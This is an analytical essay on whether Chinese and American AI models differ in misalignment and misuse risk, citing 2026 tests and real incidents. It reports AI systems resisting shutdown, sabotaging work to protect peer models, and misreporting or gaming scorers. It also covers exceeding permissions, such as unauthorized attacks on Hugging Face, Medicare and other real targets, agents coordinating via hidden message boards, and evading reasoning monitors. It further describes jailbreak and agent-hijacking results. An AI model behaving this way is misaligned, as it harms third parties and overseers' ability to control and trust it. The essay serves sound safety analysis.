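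Anthropic's position changed most. Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate on Willison's chart, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest in this table, though different models took different tests, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues think better alignment training has made recent models more robust. If so, a developer can change this behavior a lot within a year or so, and a Chinese developer presumably could too. Alternatively, because Anthropic designed the blackmail test, its newer models may have learned to behave well in such scenarios without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere.

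### Tests with newer Chinese models

More recent Chinese models appear in Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, a study by researchers at Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 (from the company Z.ai), Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) and Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) alongside GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The benchmark has 720 software engineering requests, half in Chinese and half in English. In half of the scenarios, a user asks for something impossible without asking for deception. One example is proof that a program has no defects, based on a limited set of tests. (The other half has users openly asking for help in misleading people, so it measures compliance with bad requests.)

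Liu and colleagues count an answer to an impossible request as deceptive only if the model recognized the problem and still presented the goal as achievable. If it missed the problem, they record a hallucination or a lack of ability. This distinction is useful because making mistakes doesn't make a model misaligned. Even with no reward or pressure in the prompt, the seven models together gave deceptive answers about 50% of the time. The problem is therefore common in a group that includes the leading developers of both countries, though the pooled figure doesn't show which country's models did worse.

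The study of "peer-preservation" by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gives clearer evidence that models from both countries can misbehave in the same way. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes scenarios set in a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. The researchers never told the models to protect others. They only described another model and its past interactions with the model they were testing. In the article's example of the practical risk, a model that supervises another may inflate that model's performance review if a bad review could get it shut down.

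*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all eight models it tested protected another model in some way. The eight were GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3, two versions of Claude 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Some deliberately introduced errors into their work, some interfered with the shutdown process, and some pretended to comply or tried to copy the other model elsewhere. They did this more often for a cooperative model, but also for one they recognized as uncooperative. The highest rate was 99%, which was not typical.

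Eight models from six developers shared the behavior, roughly as we'd expect if developers who use similar methods get similar failures. We can't tell from the study which similarity is responsible. The Chinese developers may have trained on American models' outputs, or all six developers may have used much the same training text and techniques. Any of these explanations would make a large difference in misalignment between countries' models less likely.

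Resistance to shutdown looks less universal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. All three are American, and Schlatter and colleagues considered them the most capable in the group. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the other models' results are better evidence against widespread resistance than for it.

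The models were told to solve a list of problems and then learned that they would be shut down before finishing. Some may have put the assignment first because nobody had made clear which instruction mattered more, rather than because they cared about their own survival. Either way, the behavior is a problem for anyone who needs to switch off an AI system.

### Differences within one company

The UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models in a simulated network in September 2026, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

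The range within one developer is therefore 29 points, about three times the larger of the two national gaps calculated from the AM-Bench results. The comparison is rough because percentages from different tests aren't on a common scale, but it shows that judging a company by one model would be misleading, and judging a country that way would be even more so. Someone who tested only GPT-5.5 would have concluded that OpenAI's models don't do this.

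Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI ranks two of these models the other way around. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol across the company's alignment tests as a whole. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, gives figures from one of OpenAI's internal simulations. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol, or about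 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks if each model did that many. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, however.

Both rankings could be correct, because a model may break fewer rules across tens of thousands of tasks and still be more dangerous on a difficult hacking problem with its filters off. The hacking result seems more important for catastrophic risk, since one serious failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If two organizations can rank two models from the same company in opposite orders, ranking models by country would require far more tests than anyone has run.

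AISI also unintentionally collected results from the live internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

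Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of its 35 runs with Sol (3%). These rates are probably weaker evidence of a difference between the models than they appear, because the runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used instructions that an earlier one had left online.

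The other five models took no unauthorized actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each if AISI divided them evenly. A model that takes unauthorized actions in 20% of runs would take none in nine runs about 13% of the time, so their clean record is weak evidence that they are safer.

AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so AISI's errors can't fully explain the misbehavior.

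Mythos 5's record also makes Anthropic's AM-Bench result less reassuring, because a company whose model almost never misbehaves in simulated office work can have another model that misbehaves badly on a hacking task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a third kind of test, in which AISI measured how often five American models broke the rules of a hacking exercise. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. GPT-5.5, which never completed an attack in the September simulation, cheated in 11.4%.

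### Political slant

Tests of political slant give much better evidence of a national difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as for the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

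CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration has instructed it to evaluate Chinese models. When it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models, the announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to look for other evidence, which academic researchers have supplied.

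*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) finds that six of eight models that answer sensitive questions factually in English refuse or steer the answer when the same questions come in Chinese. The models recognize the topic equally well in both languages, so a failure to recognize it doesn't explain the difference. A first test with only eight items misleadingly suggested that models from several countries refused requests specifically because they concerned the Chinese Communist Party. With 32 items, this pattern was concentrated in Chinese models.

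Counting refusals misses much of the censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds that models asked questions in Chinese deflect or give only qualified help more often than they refuse outright. Such answers made up 23% of the responses to political questions in Chinese and 2% in English. Users may not notice this censorship because they still get a fluent answer.

But some of the slant depends on the language of the prompt rather than on the developer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. Answers followed the Chinese state's framing 16% of the time when the prompt was in Chinese and 6% when it was in English. Every model became more state-aligned in Chinese, by about the same amount whatever its origin. A likely reason is that the Chinese state has shaped much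 of the Chinese text available for training. If so, the state also influences models it cannot regulate, and replacing a Chinese developer with an American one would remove only part of that influence.

These results show that a political system can affect what a model says. But censorship isn't misalignment, because a Chinese company that trains its model to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square gets the behavior it wanted when the model does so. If anything, the results suggest that Chinese developers can make their models do what they want, which matters most for power concentration.

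Kimi K2 Thinking's restrictions were strong in Chinese and nearly absent in Arabic. If Moonshot wanted the same restrictions in every language, its training didn't carry over, and safety training in any country could have the same weakness. But Moonshot may have cared only about restrictions in Chinese.

### From today's behavior to catastrophe

Misconduct in these tests falls far short of catastrophic misalignment. Today's models mostly can't stop people from correcting them, so a test can't show what the models would do if they were able to. A model might blackmail a fictional executive without having any lasting aims, and one with harmful aims might behave well until it expected to succeed.

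AM-Bench gives some reason to doubt that the misconduct always reflects a considered aim. The researchers checked whether each model, in its written reasoning, recognized the threat, recognized the opportunity, recognized that taking it would be wrong, and gave a reason for its decision. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs but did all four in only 30% of its responses. In at least some of the bad runs, either it did not fully understand the situation or its written reasoning left something out. Better understanding could prevent misconduct that comes from misunderstanding, but it would make a model with bad aims more dangerous.

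Models may also notice that they are being tested. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September simulation, since Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its surroundings weren't real. A model might attack because it thinks nothing is at stake, or behave well because it suspects somebody is watching. Reading its reasoning won't necessarily show whether this happened. OpenAI found that models in the Astra class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, though mostly in tests where it had told them to try.

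The trend over time isn't clear either. OpenAI's newer model misbehaved less than its predecessor in AM-Bench, but each newer OpenAI model misbehaved more in AISI's simulation. The results may differ because good training suppresses familiar kinds of misconduct while greater ability makes new kinds possible. Developers can only train against failures they know about, and AISI points out that its method relied on knowledge of earlier incidents and that finding failures with no precedent remains an unsolved problem.

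Differences in capability also make the national comparison harder. The actor gap assumes equally capable models, but on hacking tasks AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If either went through the September simulation without completing an attack, it might be well aligned or just lack the skill. A fair test would compare several models per company, of similar age and ability, in both languages and on many kinds of task, and none of the tests described here does all of that.

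Until somebody runs such a test, the results should change our beliefs only a little. Suppose someone is 50% confident that Chinese training raises the risk of catastrophic misalignment, and thinks DeepSeek-R1's score in AM-Bench would be 1.3 times as likely if it does than if it doesn't (an invented figure). Their confidence should rise to about 57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low score should likewise make them only slightly more confident that Anthropic could control a much more capable model.

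## Tests of how easily models from different developers can be misused

A model that never misbehaves on its own may still help a person who asks for something harmful. Evaluators measure this by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it answers, often both with and without a jailbreak, which is text written to get past the model's refusals. In several of these tests, Chinese models answered far more requests than American ones. But almost all the Chinese models were open-weight and most of the American ones weren't, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to nationality.

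### DeepSeek under attack

CAISI published the best-known comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, these included requests for help with hijacking webcams and running romance scams. These are serious crimes but not catastrophes, so the 94% figure doesn't directly measure the danger of a plague or an attack on a power grid.

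CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads to make it work for the attacker instead of doing its user's task. Agents running R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

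The jailbreak results are more relevant to catastrophic misuse than the hijacking results, because hijacking usually harms the model's own user, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon needs a model that will answer questions about weapons. Hijacking is also not unique to Chinese models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others, and the more capable models weren't always more resistant.

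One security weakness does seem to come from Chinese politics. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 is up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt touches on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This endangers people who use the code but would not help an attacker who uses the model.

DeepSeek's models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks in the spring of 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for the research organization FAR.AI, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but when jailbreaks were used it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. They used three jailbreaks, which they estimate would take an attacker between 15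 minutes and two and a half hours and require no advanced expertise. One had already been shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

Testers who sent only direct requests would have given V4 Pro a perfect score. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so an attacker who got past the refusals wouldn't get much worse answers.

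### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

Another Chinese company's model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak. When it answered a jailbroken request, the answer was often less detailed than without the jailbreak.

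CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar events and documents, drawing on 31 public attacks and four malicious tasks. None of these attempts succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the American closed models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards mostly stop people whose requests sound malicious. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. Legitimate security researchers also do this work, so a developer may have good reasons to allow it.

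In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. This may be the most worrying result for catastrophic risk. However, CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, and a detailed but wrong answer might even set an attacker back.

### Kimi K3

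The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations.

K3 did worse on these tasks than the best American models. It scored 32% on the full ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it didn't achieve the most serious result, the ability to run code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3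 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gives it initial access and directs it to attack. The test used a simulated network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a much harder target.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's safeguards may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has said that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so K3 would have had few examples of it to learn from. If so, one American company's safeguards also limited what a Chinese model could do. But nobody has shown that distillation explains the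 gap, and Moonshot may just be behind in this area.

### The evaluators and their critics

CAISI's findings are easy to attack because it is part of the Commerce Department and was instructed to evaluate Chinese models. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece". He complains that CAISI didn't test other open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it used private benchmarks which outsiders can't reproduce. He also attributes DeepSeek's weak refusals to a smaller budget for safety training. Hartford makes uncensored models, so he sees less value in refusals than most people who worry about misuse do.

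His point about comparisons is a good one. The point about money doesn't excuse DeepSeek's model, which is just as easy to misuse whatever the reason, but it matters for chip policy because a company of any nationality can fix an underfunded safety program.

Two later results make it harder to dismiss CAISI's work as propaganda. CAISI reported that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, a result that an agency looking only for bad news about China could have left out. FAR.AI, which is not part of the US government, found that jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's newer model almost every time.

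Just Security makes the opposite complaint, that governments have tested Chinese models too little and too slowly. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, but Just Security says the institute's publications covered only American systems until this year.

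Just Security calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" and wants a single testing standard for models from every country. It thinks no current Chinese model would come close to passing. A single standard is sensible, and would mean judging models by their test results rather than by where their developers are headquartered. But "consistently" is too strong, given GLM-5.2's results on malicious hacking requests and hijacking.

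Chinese evaluators have begun to publish tests too. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including one involving access to potentially dangerous tools. The model still followed deceptive instructions during long tasks. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* says the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun says it took no money from DeepSeek, but a Chinese group's assessment of a Chinese company deserves the same caution as CAISI's assessments. Fangcun's tests mostly covered the model's behavior as an agent, so they don't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the jailbreaks FAR.AI used.

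### Nationality or open release?

For the safeguard tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. It used the American models through cloud services, with the same filters that the public gets. Both setups match ways people really use the models. But requests to the Chinese models had to get past only the models' trained refusals, while requests to the American models also had to get past separate filters where the developer had set them up.

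CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor that tested Kimi K3, likewise warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the filters of the company hosting the model as well as the model itself. (Ticong writes that CAISI ran every model in the 2025 evaluation from local weights. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public.)

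To separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effect of open release, evaluators would have to test American and Chinese open-weight models in the same way, and ideally some closed Chinese models too. Nobody seems to have done this thoroughly, but there is some evidence.

In the FAR.AI test, Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service rather than downloaded weights. DeepSeek could have filtered that service, or at least blocked a jailbreak that was already public. Open release therefore can't fully explain the failure, and DeepSeek's safety practices must be partly responsible. But the test didn't include an American model for comparison.

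The American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation included one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Ticong says the American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests under jailbreaks, while DeepSeek's complied with 95% to 100%. If those figures include gpt-oss, an American open-weight model resisted public jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did, and open release alone doesn't explain the gap. However, Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he gives no figures.

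The developer's practices seem to matter even among open-weight models, which anyone can download. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak and hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models tested in the same way. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* mentions earlier tests of eight open-weight models in which the developer's approach to alignment significantly affected security. Cisco sells products that protect AI models, so it benefits if customers worry about this, but its finding agrees with CAISI's.

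Closed American models don't all refuse, either. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the following percentage scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, on three cybersecurity tests.

| Model | Developer | Weights | CyberGym-E2E | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Mistral (France) | Due in October | 82 | 51 | 16 |
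| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | Open | 79 | 63 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 78 | 57 | 24 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (US) | Closed | 74 | 68 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai (China) | Open | 74 | 56 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 1 | 58 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 0 | 63 | 37 |

Artificial Analysis notes that Astra and Opus 5.5 declined some tasks. These refusals, rather than a lack of skill, probably explain their scores of 0 and 1 on CyberGym-E2E, since both do well on the other two tests. Neither nationality nor open release predicts the result on CyberGym-E2E. The French model, both Chinese models and two of the four closed American models did most or nearly all of what they were asked to do. The widest gap is between Mistral's model and Astra, but the gap between Luna and Astra, both from OpenAI, is almost as wide.

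OpenAI presumably restricts Astra more because Astra can do more damage. Mistral, by contrast, treats the lack of refusals as a selling point. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral's argument that defending software "often starts with proving that a flaw is real", which the filters on closed models can prevent. The argument has some merit, and doing well on CyberGym-E2E isn't a safeguard failure in the way that helping with a nerve agent would be. But Mistral's approach shows that a developer in a democracy can also choose to have fewer refusals for commercial reasons.

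In these comparisons, DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and open release explains only part of the difference. There is much less evidence that Chinese developers as a group have weaker safeguards than other developers of open-weight models.

### Why an open-weight model can't keep its safeguards

Even if a company trained an open-weight model to refuse every harmful request, anyone with the parameters could train it to stop refusing, because the refusals are stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. Filters like those of OpenAI and Anthropic are separate programs that run on the companies' own servers, so a downloaded model would not include them.

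Struppek and colleagues also point out that a developer can't patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If somebody discovers a jailbreak for a closed model, the company can block it for everyone and close the accounts of people who keep trying. CAISI treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easy they are to misuse, because it only tried to talk the models into helping and never altered them.

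So GLM-5.2's refusals protect mainly against people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. These include the unskilled attackers Amodei worries about, but the protection lasts only until one skilled person removes the refusals and publishes the altered model. Hartford already publishes uncensored models, apparently without bad intentions.

People who are free to alter a model can also make it safer. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. This version helps a company that wants a safer product, but an attacker can still use the original.

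### Capability matters as much as refusal

Since a developer can't keep its safeguards on an open-weight model, the safety of releasing one depends mostly on what the model can do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* describes how the company tested this by retraining the larger version of gpt-oss as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained version did not reach "High" capability, the level at which the company's rules call for strong safeguards. OpenAI was judging its own model, but it was right to test how dangerous the model could become. By contrast, no major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering hacking, biology and loss of control, according to a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Indian Express'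 *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the danger, because on most of its biological tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version. The same reasoning applies to Chinese releases. CAISI's figures suggest that American and Chinese open models were about equally good at hacking in late 2025, so an attacker then would have lost little if every Chinese open-weight model had disappeared. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the Chinese model scored 51% on one hacking benchmark and 40% on another, while gpt-oss scored 42% and 50%.

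A model that answers everything may be less useful to an attacker than a stronger one that usually refuses. Nearly every jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but CAISI (2026) estimated its score on a set of difficult hacking challenges at only 32%. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had the same score, and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

In the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in 10% of its attempts, and its safeguards did not interfere. The best American model completed it in 70%, with its developer's filters switched off. For a rough comparison, suppose an attacker could get the American model to cooperate in 8% of attempts with the filters on, a figure borrowed from CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test. The attacker would then succeed 8% × 70% = 5.6% of the time, and would do better with K3. The American model would be the better choice if it cooperated more than one time in seven.

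The 8% comes from different models and much simpler requests, so it may be far off. K3's 10% is one success in ten attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The calculation also leaves out repeated attempts. An attacker can try again with either model. OpenAI or Anthropic might notice and close the account, but nobody monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

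The actor gap is defined for equally capable models, so suppose instead that K3 were as capable as the best American model. The attacker would succeed 70% of the time with K3 and 5.6% of the time with the American model. Missing safeguards therefore become much more dangerous as open-weight models improve. This is the best argument from misuse for denying chips to Chinese developers, who currently make the strongest open-weight models. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46, GLM-5.3 scores 45 and Kimi K3 scores 44, while Mistral Large 4, the best model from outside the United States and China, scores 38.

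How much denying chips to Chinese companies would help depends on who else releases open-weight models. Mistral Large 4 already scores higher on CyberGym-E2E than either of the Chinese models in the table, and Mistral plans to release its weights. If a French or American company soon publishes a model as capable as the one a Chinese company would have published, an attacker can use that one instead.

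## Records of accidents, attacks and safety practice

Experimenters choose the targets a model faces in a test, and most are simulated. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computers that nobody had meant them to access. Every developer whose agents are known to have done this is American. American companies also run the most capable agents and publish more about their failures, so this doesn't show that they are more careless than Chinese companies.

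### Hugging Face

The largest of these incidents was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI traces it to May, when agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. On May 26 an agent used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much it mattered. They rebuilt the store, which incidentally wiped the messages, and restarted the company's hacking evaluations. By July 8 the agents had a new message board.

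METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study AI risk, analyzed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13 and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says the agents had misunderstood the scorer and gained nothing.

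Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It published a warning on July 16 and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company admitted its involvement two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

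OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. If the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

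Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded from review how well its safeguards worked and the full extent of the break-in. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to trace such incidents to their root causes, which METR thinks could take weeks or months.

### Government websites

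On June 19, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. After failing to get private data from another health agency, the agent took public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

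This breach did much less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but it is more worrying in one way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, whereas this agent's job was to research medical spending. A developer can isolate its hacking tests far more easily than it can isolate every agent that looks something up.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12 but told the Australian authorities only on September 10, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff didn't see the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

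On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US federal websites during the summer (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

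OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause to a different event, in which a research model gained limited internet access in September through a configuration error. Training resumed on October 1 after about six days, compared with the six months of a two-year lead that Amodei imagined spending on safety. Six days is long enough to fix a configuration error, but probably not to work out why a company's models exploit such errors.

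OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so the cases in the news are a small part of what happened at this one company.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, at a total of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

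In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data, and continued after recognizing that the company was probably real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated. A third, unreleased model stopped when it realized that its target was real.

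The companies were often slow to notice what their agents had done.

| Breach | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 10–13 | July 19–20 | By July 21 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Earliest of three (Anthropic) | April | July 23–24 | July 27, if it could be reached |

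US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught its incidents. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the breaches either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the breaches might still be unknown.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity". If a company with all the transcripts needs months to decide whether it had an accident or a misaligned model, outsiders shouldn't put much weight on early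 labels.

Less is public about the other two companies. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company during security testing, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). A Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test in May, according to a Ukrainian news report on the Medicare breach. That report calls the Gemini incident the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April. The Google case therefore deserves less weight than the others.

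The article from Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, quotes a computer scientist at Imperial College London who thinks that warnings about a model's hacking skill conveniently advertise the model. A desire for publicity may well affect how companies describe these incidents, but it does not explain well why they admit to them, since the admissions brought congressional letters and angered a prime minister.

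### Reports from China

Chinese agents have misbehaved in similar ways, as far as the public record shows. A research team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being asked. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and set off internal security alarms. The team disclosed the incident itself, so Chinese developers make at least some incidents public.

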